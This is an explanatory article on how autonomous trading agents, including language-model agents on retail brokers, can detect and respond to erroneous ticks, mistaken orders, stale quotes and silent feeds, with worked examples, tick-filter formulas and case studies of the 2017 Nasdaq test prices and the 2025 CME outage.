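# How autonomous financial agents should act when live input feeds look wrong

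## Market feeds, trading agents and the problem of doubtful data

A trading agent is a program that buys and sells financial assets on someone's behalf, often without a person approving each order. It observes the market only through a feed, a stream of market data or news that arrives while it trades. The feed is usually accurate enough to rely on. When it shows something strange, such as a price that has halved in an instant, the agent has to work out whether the market has changed or the data is wrong. A real crash and a broken feed can look the same for the first few seconds, and a sensible response to a crash may be an expensive mistake if the feed is broken, or vice versa.

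### How a price reaches an agent

A share doesn't have a single price at any moment. An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which is a list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the bid, and the lowest price a waiting seller will accept is the ask. The gap between the two is the spread.

Suppose buyers are waiting for 200 shares at $39.98 and 500 more at $39.95, and the cheapest seller wants $40.02. A trader who places an order to sell 300 shares at once gets $39.98 a share for the first 200 and $39.95 a share for the other 100. The best bid is now three cents lower because the orders at $39.98 have been filled. The exchange publishes the changed quotes and a trade report with the price, size and time of each match, and each of these updates is called a tick.

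The price shown on a screen is usually that of the last trade. An owner who wants to sell now should care more about the current bid and how many shares people want to buy at that price.

In the United States, the same stock trades on more than a dozen exchanges and on private venues. Each exchange sells a direct feed of its own activity, which is fast and often includes every order in the book. A central processor combines the best quotes from all the exchanges with trade reports from exchanges and private venues into a consolidated feed, which includes the best bid and ask in the country. This feed has less detail and arrives slightly later. Firms that compete on speed buy the direct feeds. Nearly everyone else gets prices from a broker or data vendor, which processes one or both kinds of feed and provides the result through an API (application programming interface). An API is a standard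 way for one program to request data from another.

Any link in this chain can delay, drop or garble a tick before it reaches the agent, and the agent usually can't tell which link did it. An API can also add gaps, since an agent that has to request each quote sees nothing between requests. The retail broker Robinhood, for example, gives customers' agents a tool that returns real-time quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time, along with each stock's previous closing price, according to its *Trading with your agent*. The previous close gives the agent at least one older price to compare with a strange new one.

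Feeds carry more than prices. Robinhood (2026) announced in September that its agents would be able to subscribe to data from 11 outside companies, including satellite images, weather forecasts and a tool that detects which stocks people are discussing on social media. An exchange can confirm the trade or offer that a price refers to, but a surge in discussion of a stock doesn't refer to anything that can be confirmed in the same way.

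### Positions and liquidity

An agent that owns shares has a long position and gains when the price rises. An agent with a short position has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, so it gains when the price falls. The same false tick can therefore look like a large loss in one account and a large gain in another. The owner of a share can lose at most what the share cost, while a short seller's possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

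Liquidity is the amount that someone can trade quickly without moving the price much. The 300-share order above moved the bid by three cents. In a stock with only a few waiting buyers, the same order might have moved the bid by a dollar.

Market makers are trading firms that supply liquidity by posting a bid and an ask at the same time, hoping to earn the spread between them repeatedly. Anyone who accepts a price already in the order book takes liquidity. Most retail orders take liquidity, and Robinhood earns money by sending them to trading firms that pay for them. As The Information explained in July 2026, those firms do best when a customer's trade is unlikely to signal a broader market move. Agents could disrupt that arrangement if they trade on new information faster than people do, although it was too early to know.

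A taker that stops trading bears most of the consequences itself, but a market maker that stops also removes its bids and asks from the book. The next person who needs to sell then finds fewer buyers, as happened in the crash of 6 May 2010.

### Two kinds of agent and one loop

Conventional algorithms have long handled much of the trading in US stocks. They apply fixed rules or statistical models to numbers, and the fast ones react in well under a millisecond. They cannot determine why a price fell unless a programmer has given them a way to do so.

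Language-model agents are newer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes them as autonomous systems that use a large language model's reasoning for tasks such as predicting markets, choosing a portfolio and assessing risk. Unlike older algorithms, they can adapt and use context because they read ordinary language. Some only search for signals that might predict prices, while others decide whether to buy, hold or sell. Many published designs split the work among language models playing different roles, with analysts and researchers reporting to a manager and a trader.

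When a feed looks wrong, the second kind of agent can search for a headline that explains a fall, which a simple price rule can't do. But a false headline can mislead it, and it is slow, since a model typically needs seconds to answer and a team of models needs longer. In the multi-role designs, the trader may see only an analyst's summary that treats the odd tick as true. In practice the two kinds can overlap, because a language model can set a strategy and leave the execution to a conventional algorithm.

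Both kinds of agent run the same basic loop: they read the feed and the account, decide, send an order, and update the account. FinAgent Orchestration's manual *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes one example, a program that connects agents to the broker. The program first reads the customer's portfolio and buying power (the money available for new purchases). It then gets quotes for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index and for anything else the customer holds. The model receives this snapshot and proposes orders. The program runs each proposal through risk checks, asks Robinhood to review the ones that pass, and submits them only if the operator has switched on live execution.

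This loop has two weak points that are easy to miss. First, the market keeps moving while the model processes a snapshot of it. Second, a broker normally values a portfolio by multiplying the number of shares by the latest price, so a wrong price can enter the loop twice, once as a quote and again as a sudden loss in the account. If an agent checks the quote against its account balance, a match may not confirm the price, because both numbers can come from the same tick.

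### How widely language-model agents trade

Robinhood has published the clearest figures. It began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026, and by early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for these agents, The Information reported. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had such an account, according to Robinhood.

That is fast growth from a small base. Robinhood had roughly 29 million customers at the time, so about one in 200 had opened an agentic account, and some of those may not have traded with it. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts mainly for research, and others set agents against each other to see which did best.

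The money involved is smaller still. On Robinhood's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. That was well under a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. The average balance would be perhaps $1,700 if the number of accounts had not grown since September, but it probably had, which would make the average lower.

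Robinhood says that agents *use its tools* almost 30 million times a day, which counts requests for quotes as well as orders. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses per account per day, which looks much more like programs checking prices than trading. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which gives the impression of much more trading.

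Still, access is widening. In September Robinhood announced agents that live inside its own app and need no technical setup, and by the October call Tenev described them as available. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the customer picked one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other firms, including Webull, Public, eToro and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents, though Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* notes that older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE were not on the list. Wang and Saxena add two services, RockAlpha and Composer, where language-model agents already manage real money.

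Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read all of the customer's accounts, including positions, balances and order history, but can place trades only in the dedicated agentic account. The possible loss is therefore roughly limited to whatever the customer moved into that account. At first, agents could only buy stocks and sell the ones they held. Robinhood soon added options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a stock, and in July it was planning to add cryptocurrency.

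Robinhood's app requires the customer to approve each trade by default, but the customer can turn this setting off at any time. Robinhood also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock, and suggested running one overnight to look for opportunities, when only the agent is watching the feed. One of its example instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. An agent that follows this literally will buy even if the feed wrongly shows a fall. Robinhood warns on the same page that agents may act on "incomplete or outdated information" and may be hard to stop in real time, and it leaves responsibility for the trades with the customer.

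With sums this small, retail agents are unlikely to move a large company's share price today. They could have more effect on a stock with few buyers, or if far more money followed the same few models. Wang and Saxena point out that builders copy a small number of published designs that share models and news feeds, so a single shock can reach many agents at once. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among AI trading agents.

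### A 50% fall in one tick

In a hypothetical case, an agent holds 300 shares of a company. The last trade was at $40.00, so the holding is worth $12,000. The next tick is $20.00, and the account now shows $6,000. No news has arrived, the company has not split its shares, and the owner is asleep.

Perhaps nobody traded at $20 and a digit was corrupted between the exchange and the API, in which case the shares are still worth about $12,000 and the loss isn't real. Perhaps someone sold at $20 by mistake, and the price will be back near $40 within a minute. Or the company may have collapsed and better-informed investors sold first, in which case each further dollar the stock falls will cost the owner another $300. The agent could request a new quote, search for headlines or check a second source, but this takes time, and the owner remains exposed to price changes in the meantime.

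The agent has roughly four options. It can continue, accepting $20 as the price and following its strategy. An agent instructed to limit losses would then sell all 300 shares, while one instructed to buy after a fall would buy more. It can halt, sending no new orders for a time. It would still hold the 300 shares, and any order already waiting in the book would stay there unless the agent cancelled it. It can hedge by taking a second position meant to offset the risk of the first, such as a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. Or it can escalate by handing the decision to a person, together with the evidence and a safe default that applies until that person answers.

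Some of these responses are easy to combine. For example, an agent can halt and escalate at the same time. Halting and hedging are harder to combine because a hedge is a new order, and the agent may have to price it using the same suspect feed.

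## Bad data, mistaken orders and real price moves

The $20 price could be an erroneous tick, which is a reported price at which nobody traded or offered to trade. It could also come from a mistaken order, which is a real order with the wrong size, price or instrument, or the market may have truly revalued the company. An ordinary sell order that reaches a nearly empty order book can produce the same kind of abnormal price as a mistaken one.

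The agent's operator needs to know whether it could have traded at $20, and whether $20 is a fair estimate of the shares' value. Both are true if investors have revalued the company, and neither is true if the tick is erroneous. After a mistaken order, the agent can trade at $20 even though the price is useless as a measure of value. When a Citigroup trader mistakenly sold far too many European shares in May 2022, for example, the buyers got them cheaply. Unless the exchange cancels the trade, an owner who sells during a fall like that gets too little for the shares, and the buyer gets a bargain.

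Whether a price is "wrong" depends on its use. *Filtering of high frequency time series data*, a patent describing the filter of the data firm Olsen & Associates, counts a quote as an error only if it is neither a correctly reported trade price nor a price at which someone could have traded at that moment. By that definition, a mistaken order produces valid data. Researchers often discard valid data. *Realised Kernels in Practice* (Barndorff-Nielsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) explains that discarding many observations can improve an estimate of volatility, because noisy ticks distort a method that weights every tick equally. *Estimation of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process Using Ultra-High-Frequency Data* (2018) removes large jumps because the model it fits doesn't allow for them. That is reasonable for fitting a model, but an agent that traded on the cleaned series would miss the moves that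 matter most to its account.

### The Nasdaq test prices of July 2017

On Monday 3 July 2017 the US stock market closed at 1 p.m., three hours early, ahead of a holiday. Fortune (2017) reported that at around 6:30 p.m. some financial websites began to show absurd prices for large technology companies. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* reported that 24 securities were affected, with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all shown at $123.47. Nasdaq said nobody had traded at those prices, which makes this a clear case of a data error.

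The prices were test data. According to a Nasdaq statement quoted by Finextra, the UTP (the consolidated feed for Nasdaq-listed stocks) had sent out the data as part of its normal process, and some outside firms had wrongly passed it on. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) adds that the tests ran daily and names Google, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg's own parent company among those that displayed the prices. It isn't clear who was at fault. Nasdaq called it a vendor problem, but PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a person familiar with one of the vendors blamed Nasdaq for changing its tests without warning. FactSet and Nasdaq's own website showed correct prices at the time.

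Press accounts disagree about what the screens showed. DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (2017) reported Amazon down 87% and Microsoft up 79%. Both figures fit a price of $123.47, since Amazon had been trading near $950 and Microsoft near $69. But Bloomberg and Fortune reported Microsoft down by more than half. Bloomberg also reported Apple up 348% at one stage, although $123.47 would have been a fall for Apple. Either some reporters made mistakes or some screens also showed other test prices.

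The market had been closed for hours and about two dozen companies had the same price to the cent, so an agent had good reason to doubt the data even without knowing about the test. A program that checks each stock separately would have missed the matching prices. Comparing Google with Yahoo wouldn't have helped, because both were displaying the same test data.

The closed market limited the damage, though an agent with a standing instruction to buy after a price fall could have queued an order to buy Amazon shares at the next opening. Test quotes are an old problem. The Olsen patent describes data contributors who send a fake quote early in the morning to check their connection, and others who send a long series of steadily rising quotes over a weekend. Each step in such a series looks plausible, so the test can be recognized only from the whole pattern.

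### How tick filters work

The usual defence is a filter that compares each tick with its neighbours. Brownlees and Gallo (2006), in *Financial Econometric Analysis at Ultra–High Frequency*, proposed a simple one that researchers still use. For each price p, the filter takes a window of k nearby ticks and sets aside the most extreme tenth of them. It then calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the rest, and keeps the tick if

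|p − m| < 3s + γ

The constant γ (gamma) is a small sum of money. Without it, a run of identical prices would give a standard deviation of zero, and the filter would reject the next one-cent change.

Suppose the local mean is $100, the standard deviation is $0.05 and γ is $0.06. The permitted distance is 3 × 0.05 + 0.06 = $0.21, so the filter keeps prices between $99.79 and $100.21. It rejects both a false tick at $98 and a true trade at $98 that begins a 2% fall, because both are $2 from the mean. Brownlees and Gallo write that cleaning aims to remove ticks that don't reflect market activity, but that in practice such methods seem unable to do more than detect outliers.

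The number of ticks removed depends heavily on γ. Brownlees and Gallo tried several values on about 362,000 trades in General Electric shares from April 2002. With a 60-tick window, a γ of two cents removed 647 ticks and a γ of six cents removed 302. They had no list of known errors to check against, so they compared charts of the cleaned prices and preferred two cents.

*VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)* (Cipollini, Cruciani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same filter, with a γ of six cents, to 40 large US stocks from 2015 to January 2026. On an average day the filter removes between 0.04% of ticks (Verizon) and 0.49% (Alphabet). Some of that difference probably comes from share prices rather than errors. Alphabet and Amazon, which have the two highest rates, traded at well over $1,000 a share for years, and six cents is a much tighter allowance at that price than on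 a $50 stock like Verizon. An agent that watches many stocks should therefore scale γ to the price. The number of ticks removed also varies widely from day to day. For Tesla, the median was 311 and the maximum was 38,548, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether the feed was faulty on that worst day or prices really moved sharply.

Barndorff-Nielsen and colleagues use the median instead of the mean, which makes their filter less sensitive to a run of bad ticks. They also delete any trade priced above the quoted ask plus the spread or below the quoted bid minus the spread. With a bid of $39.98 and an ask of $40.02, they keep only trades priced from $39.94 to $40.06.

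This second check uses separate evidence, but it can fail badly in a fast market. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) describes such a failure in data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates on 18 September 2007. Trade reports fell behind the quotes, so a filter of this kind compared old trades with new quotes, deleted most of the trades and left an artificial jump in the cleaned series.

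Christensen and colleagues fixed this by looking for a matching quote up to one second after the trade, and then up to 20 minutes before it. On an average day, their method flagged 18,705 of SPY's roughly 435,000 trades as suspicious, and all but 1,043 of those matched a real quote. Some matches must be coincidences, since prices can move a lot in 20 minutes. Still, most odd-looking trades in SPY seem to have been real ones that arrived late or out of order.

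Filters also make mistakes at predictable times. *Entropy and efficiency of the ETF market* (2016) applied the Brownlees and Gallo rule to one-minute prices of 55 exchange-traded funds. Most of the prices it removed came from the beginning and end of the trading day, when large swings are normal, so many were probably genuine. The loss was negligible for that study, which needed only a representative series. It matters more for a trading agent, because a filter is most likely to reject the first ticks of a crash, which are the ones the agent's owner most needs.

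### Why a filter that can wait does better

The Brownlees and Gallo filter can't run live as published, because its window normally includes about as many ticks after the doubtful one as before it.

The same $98 tick can be judged against the 30 ticks before it and the 30 after. If the tick was false, the later ticks are back near $100. The mean is still $100 and the permitted distance is still $0.21, so the filter rejects the tick. If the fall was real, the later ticks are near $98. The mean is now about $99 and the standard deviation about $1, so the permitted distance is about $3.06. The tick is only $1 from the mean, so the filter keeps it. The filter uses the same formula in both cases and can tell them apart only because it includes the later ticks.

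The wait depends on how often the stock trades. In Cipollini and colleagues' data, Microsoft had 140,653 ticks on one day, and El Pollo Loco, a small restaurant chain, had 3,400 on another. If ticks were evenly spread over the trading day, 30 of them would take about five seconds for Microsoft and nearly three and a half minutes for El Pollo Loco.

A live filter can use only past prices. If its window holds the last 60 ticks, including those it has rejected, it starts to accept the new price after about nine ticks at $98. If the window leaves out rejected ticks, the mean stays at $100 and the filter can reject true prices indefinitely. A programmer could easily make that mistake, because keeping bad ticks out of the average looks safer.

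Some live filters accept a large price change if it persists. NinjaTrader's *Real-time Tick Filter*, a feature of a trading platform for individuals, flags a tick that differs from the last valid price by more than a set percentage, but accepts it if the two previous ticks were also flagged. A real fall therefore gets through on the third tick, but so does an error that lasts three ticks. The Olsen patent describes how an error can last that long. A currency price rises from 1.3498 to 1.3505, but the feed reports 1.3405 because one digit failed to update. If the quoting software stores the wrong digit, a long series of bad quotes can follow.

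Olsen's own, more elaborate filter compares each new quote with all the recent ones in its window and gives it a credibility score between 0 and 1. Users typically ignore quotes that score below 0.5. According to the patent, this method might reject the new price level for too long after a large real jump, so the filter also tests whether a jump has occurred. It gives the older quotes less weight and accepts the new level if the recent quotes then fit together better. In historical mode the filter can later restore quotes it first rejected, but in real-time mode it has to score each quote before the next one arrives.

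The patent also warns against running several full-strength filters one after another, since together they may reject too much data during a fast price move. A retail agent can end up with several such filters without its owner knowing if the data vendor, the broker and the agent's own program each clean the prices.

Some data companies have moved away from cleaning. Databento's *Working with high-frequency market data* advises customers not to clean their market data, though the company has an interest in the question because it sells such data. Tick Data, another vendor, says it is phasing out the filter that its white paper describes. For an agent, the sensible compromise is to keep every raw tick and flag the doubtful ones, so that a later step can reverse the judgement.

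### Real falls usually pass through the prices in between

An agent that can't wait for later ticks can still look at the path the price took. Christensen and colleagues studied the 30 Dow Jones stocks, two index funds and three currency pairs from January 2007 to March 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis. They estimated how much of the total variation in prices came from true jumps, where the price skips from one level to another with nothing in between. For the Dow stocks, the estimate was about 1.3% using every trade, 7.3% using one price every five minutes, and 11.9% using one every 15 minutes.

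Most apparent jumps were fast moves whose intermediate prices were missing from the coarser data. The paper's main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. On a five-minute chart, S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) seem to jump several times. The trade-by-trade chart shows a steep, very volatile fall in which it is hard to find any jump.

In a heavily traded stock, a fall from $40 to $20 in a single tick is therefore much more suspicious than the same fall spread over hundreds of trades. This test is weaker outside the conditions the study covers, which are very liquid instruments in active trading hours. Companies often publish bad news while the market is closed, so the next opening price can be far below the last close. A small stock can also fall a long way in one trade because there are few bids.

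Christensen and colleagues point out that someone who looks at the market only occasionally will see a fast move as a jump. A language-model agent that requests a quote every minute is in that position, so a real crash will look to it much like a corrupted tick. If the API offers a list of recent trades, the agent should request it before concluding anything from the price gap between two snapshots.

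### What a second venue adds

Agents will often have to act on probabilities. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent's operator has collected 1,000 ticks that each showed a sudden 2% fall, and later found that 900 were data errors, 80 came from mistaken orders and 20 were true revaluations. Suppose also that a second trading venue shows the same fall within a second or so in 2% of the data errors, 50% of the mistaken orders and 95% of the revaluations. The figure for mistaken orders is between the other two because a mistaken order may exhaust the bids on only one exchange.

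Bayes' rule says that the probability of a cause, once the evidence is in, is proportional to how common the cause was beforehand multiplied by how likely the evidence is under that cause. Counting ticks gives the same result:

| Cause | Ticks | Chance that the second venue shows the fall | Ticks where it does | Share if it does | Share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | 900 | 0.02 | 18 | 23% | 96% |
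| Mistaken order | 80 | 0.50 | 40 | 52% | 4% |
| Revaluation | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 25% | 0.1% |

If the second venue shows no fall, the agent can be fairly confident that the data is bad. If it does show the fall, the probability of a data error drops from 90% to 23%, so someone could probably trade at that price. But the most likely explanation is now a mistaken order, and the probability of a true revaluation is still only about 25%, so the price is probably wrong as an estimate of value. An agent that treats the confirmation as proof of bad news and sells will be wrong about three times in four.

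The result depends heavily on the second venue being independent. Suppose both prices reach the agent through one vendor, so a data error shows up in both 60% of the time. Then 540 of the 599 confirmed falls, or 90%, are data errors, and the agent has learned almost nothing from the second price.

The same calculation can include later evidence. Suppose the price is still down after five minutes in 10% of data errors, 10% of mistaken orders and 90% of revaluations. Among the 77 confirmed falls, the expected numbers still down after five minutes are then 1.8, 4 and 17.1, so the probability of a revaluation rises to about 75%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, which is optimistic, because an error that has already reached two venues probably has a common source and may well last longer than most.

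The starting figures matter just as much. A direct exchange feed should produce far fewer data errors than a free website, and the SPY figures above suggest that late reports should have their own row. An operator would have to count the faults in the agent's own feed, separately for large and small falls, before trusting percentages like these.

### Other evidence and how long it takes

The table below lists other evidence an agent can use. The waits are rough estimates for a heavily traded US stock and exclude the time the agent needs to fetch the data and reason about it.

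| Evidence | Typical wait | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and calendar | None | A large move while the market is closed suggests test data |
| Size of the trade | None | A fall on a few shares is weak evidence of a revaluation |
| Bid and ask | Under a second | Unchanged quotes suggest a false or late trade report |
| Related instruments | Under a second to several seconds | A fall in options on the stock, or in similar companies, suggests real news |
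| Notice of an exchange pause | Seconds | Shows that the venue has registered the move too |
| News or a company statement | Seconds to hours | Can explain a revaluation, if the report is true |
| Reversal | Seconds to hours | A quick recovery points to an error or a mistaken order |
| Corrected or cancelled trades | Minutes to hours | The closest thing to a final answer |

A very large trade may be reported at an old price, because exchanges let traders report such trades late, so its size doesn't confirm the current price. Christensen and colleagues show five clear outliers in SPY on the morning of 11 March 2011. Four of them were trades of 100,000 shares or more, large enough to qualify for delayed reporting. When a suspicious SPY trade matched an earlier quote, the quote came about 48 seconds before the trade report on average.

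Related instruments are useful only if they trade in separate markets. An option price that a broker's software calculates from the latest share price will fall along with a false tick, and so will the estimated value of a fund that holds the share. The agent therefore needs actual bids or trades in the option or the fund.

A price reversal is the best way to tell a mistaken order from a revaluation, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to buy at the bottom. It also can't separate a mistaken order from a data error, because the price returns to its old level after both. The agent needs the exchange's record to tell those two apart. Brownlees and Gallo first removed every trade that the exchange had marked as incorrect or late, then applied their statistical filter to the rest. Cipollini and colleagues couldn't do this, because their supplier doesn't provide the marks that identify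 cancelled or out-of-sequence trades. An agent on a retail API may well have the same problem, so its operator should check which of these marks the API passes on.

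## Stale quotes and silent feeds

A filter that catches prices out of line with their neighbours misses a stale quote, which looks normal because it was correct when the exchange sent it. If the $40 stock collapses while the feed is frozen, the agent still sees a price of $40.00 and a healthy account, so it has no obvious reason to act.

### Event time, receipt time and decision time

Event time is when a trade happens or a quote changes at the exchange. Receipt time is when the agent receives that data, and decision time is when it commits to an order based on it. Suppose a quote changes at 10:00:00.0, the agent receives it at 10:00:00.3, and the agent finishes reasoning and commits to an order at 10:04:00. The quote was 0.3 seconds old on receipt and four minutes old at the decision. A program that checks age only when data arrives would accept this quote.

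An API may provide only one timestamp, with no explanation of which time it is. If it is the time the vendor answered the request, every quote looks new, even after the vendor has lost its connection to the exchange. An operator can test this by requesting the same quote twice while the market is closed. The timestamp will move forward if it is a response time and stay the same if it is an event time.

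An old quote isn't necessarily stale. In a thinly traded stock, the best bid can stand unchanged for five minutes and still be available.

Traders also use "stale quote" for one of their own orders that has sat in the book too long. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $40.02, and good news then makes them worth $40.30. A faster trader can buy at $40.02 before the market maker cancels, which traders call picking off the quote. This can happen even when the feed is working, but a frozen feed makes the problem worse because the agent doesn't know to cancel. After the Nasdaq "flash freeze" of August 2013, when price updates stopped, the exchange left customers to cancel their own open orders and processed the stale ones once trading resumed, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq-Listed Equities, ETFs, and Options Resume Trading After 'Flash Freeze'*.

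### Telling a quiet market from a dead feed

If no tick has arrived for 30 seconds, either nothing has happened or the feed has stopped. On the days counted earlier, Microsoft had a tick every 0.17 seconds on average and El Pollo Loco had one every 6.9 seconds. If ticks arrive at random with an average gap of g seconds, the chance that a gap lasts longer than s seconds is e^(−s/g). For El Pollo Loco and 30 seconds, this is about 1.3%, or roughly 43 such silences in a day of 3,400 ticks. For Microsoft it is practically zero. Real ticks come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this formula predicts, but each stock still needs its own limit on how long a silence can last before the agent suspects the feed.

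Sequence numbers let a receiver detect lost messages. The sender numbers each message, so a receiver that gets number 1,041 and then 1,044 has missed two. Either one might have cancelled the best bid, so the agent's copy of the order book is unreliable until it recovers them. Databento's *Unrecovered gaps in Live data for Nasdaq TotalView* describes a case in which the vendor's system lost messages during a burst of Nasdaq data, failed to recover them under the load, and marked the order book as possibly bad. A program that reads only the price field would ignore that mark. Exchanges also check the sequence numbers of messages they receive. CME Group (2025) explains that if a new order arrives with a higher sequence number than expected, its system replies that it has not applied the order.

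An agent can't detect a completely silent feed from sequence numbers, because a gap only shows when a later message arrives. Many feeds therefore send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals when there is nothing else to send. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Blames Network Issues for Friday Options Data Outages* reported interruptions of 17, 40 and 62 seconds on Nasdaq's options exchanges in one day, followed by one of almost 12 minutes. In an option that rarely trades, a 17-second interruption looks like a quiet spell unless the agent notices the missing heartbeats.

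A clock check compares event time with receipt time. The difference is normally small and steady. If it grows, messages are probably queuing somewhere, as quotes from the New York Stock Exchange did on 6 May 2010. The check works only if the clocks agree. If the agent's clock is two seconds slow, a two-second-old quote looks new, and a new one appears to have arrived two seconds before its event time. Nasdaq (2026) offers firms with servers in its data center an antenna service that lets them synchronize their clocks to GPS time. An ordinary internet time service is enough for a retail agent.

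| Situation | Sequence numbers | Heartbeats | Event times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet market | No gap | Arrive on time | Last tick gets older |
| Lost messages | Gap | Arrive on time | New ticks look recent |
| Delayed feed | No gap | Often late | New ticks are already old |
| Dead connection to the agent | Nothing to check | Stop | Last tick gets older |
| Vendor cut off from the exchange | No gap | May continue | Last tick gets older |

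The first and last rows can look identical, because a heartbeat shows only that the machine sending it is working. The agent can tell them apart by checking other stocks from the same exchange. If Apple, Microsoft and everything else stop updating in the same second, the feed has almost certainly failed.

A fault at Nasdaq on 15 October 2026 fits the second row. A network problem at its data center in Carteret, New Jersey, caused intermittent gaps in the data for all three of its US stock exchanges, according to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. The fault hit both the primary and secondary feeds from Carteret, and Nasdaq told clients to switch to a feed from Chicago and request the missing messages. The gaps began at about 11:27 a.m. and ended by 2:25 p.m., and Nasdaq said trading was unaffected, according to 鲍's *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. An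 age check on the latest tick would probably have passed for much of that time because ticks kept arriving between the gaps.

### How far a price drifts while a quote ages

Once an agent knows the age of a quote, it can estimate how far the price has probably moved:

expected move = σ × √(t / T)

Here σ (sigma) is annual volatility, the standard deviation of a year's returns, t is the quote's age in seconds, and T is the number of trading seconds in a year. US stocks trade for 23,400 seconds a day on about 252 days a year, so T is 5,896,800. With 40% volatility, the expected move after 20 seconds is 0.40 × √(20 / 5,896,800), or about 0.07%. After 240 seconds, it is about 0.26%.

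On a $40 share, those moves are about three cents and ten cents. They are standard deviations, so the real move will be larger roughly one time in three. The formula uses a square root because random rises and falls partly cancel out, so a wait 12 times as long gives a move only about 3.5 times as large.

An operator can also turn the formula around to set an age limit. If the largest acceptable expected move is m, the oldest acceptable quote has an age of T × (m / σ)². For an m of 0.1%, the limits are:

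| Annual volatility | Oldest acceptable quote |
|---|---|
| 20% | 147 seconds |
| 40% | 37 seconds |
| 80% | 9 seconds |
| 400% | 0.4 seconds |

A volatility of 400% a year corresponds to about 25% a day, which is possible for a single stock in a crash. A fixed limit of 30 seconds would be needlessly strict for the least volatile stock here and about 80 times too loose for the most volatile.

Even these limits are too loose in a crash. The formula assumes that prices are as likely to rise as fall, but in a crash they mostly fall. A price that falls steadily by 1% a minute is 4% lower after 240 seconds, about 16 times the move calculated above. Feeds are also more likely to fall behind when messages arrive in bursts, as Databento's did, so an agent can't assume that delays come at random. The formula doesn't account for overnight news either, because T counts only trading hours.

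If the agent estimates volatility (σ) from the same feed and the feed freezes, the estimate falls towards zero and the permitted age grows without limit. The program needs a minimum value for σ, and preferably a second estimate from another source.

### A slow agent makes fresh data stale

TradingAgents is a popular open-source multi-role design. Wang and Saxena timed five complete runs in its fastest configuration and found a median of more than 240 seconds per decision. They give typical delays of about one second for intraday trading and ten seconds for daily trading. Larger models or longer reasoning would make TradingAgents slower. The released code also doesn't send live orders, so a working version would add the broker's delay.

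A 0.26% drift may be acceptable to someone who plans to hold a stock for months, but it is a more serious problem when the agent needs to react to a shock. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, enough time for at most four TradingAgents decisions.

A single small model is much faster, though still slow compared with conventional algorithms. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, puts the latency of even lightweight language models at hundreds of milliseconds. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such models, cites a simulated high-frequency trading test in which a model with 14 billion parameters took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision. Its trading results improved as it got faster, even when the speedup made its answers somewhat worse. The fastest specialized hardware the paper mentions responds in 13.9 nanoseconds.

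The agent's schedule adds to the delay. The test setup in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) calls its agent once every 300 seconds, so an open order can go unattended for five minutes. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that delaying agents' decisions systematically harmed their performance. But those agents seem to have made decisions daily, so the result doesn't show how much a delay of a few seconds would hurt.

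The simplest fix is to fetch a new quote after the model has finished and before the order goes out. Ordinary code can compare it with the quote the model used and discard the decision if the price has moved too far. A limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better, also caps the cost of acting on old data. But if nobody fills it immediately, it stays in the order book, where a faster trader can take advantage of it once its price is out of date, so it should have a short expiry time.

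### The CME outage of 28 November 2025

CME Group runs the main US futures exchanges, whose prices other markets use as a reference. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, it emailed clients that its markets had halted. According to The Trade's *CME Group markets remain halted*, the outage had begun a minute earlier. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cooling had failed at the data center that houses CME's systems. CME expected a short outage and chose not to switch to its backup site near New York, but the outage lasted about ten hours.

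An oil trader in Singapore told Doherty and colleagues that the first alert seemed like a hoax because trades and quotes were still streaming in. The screen froze a few minutes later. A trader in London suspected a Wi-Fi fault. An agent that read the exchange's notices could have detected the halt several minutes before one that monitored only prices.

An age check would have quickly caught the frozen prices in a heavily traded contract, even on a holiday evening. It couldn't have shown whether the fault was at CME or in the agent's own connection, but other feeds that were still arriving would have helped settle that.

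The check could have failed for an agent that got its prices from a broker. Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* reported that some brokers used internal data to quote prices to clients after the official benchmarks froze. Such quotes can have new timestamps even though the reference market has stopped updating. An agent that trades on broker quotes should therefore watch the reference market separately, if it can.

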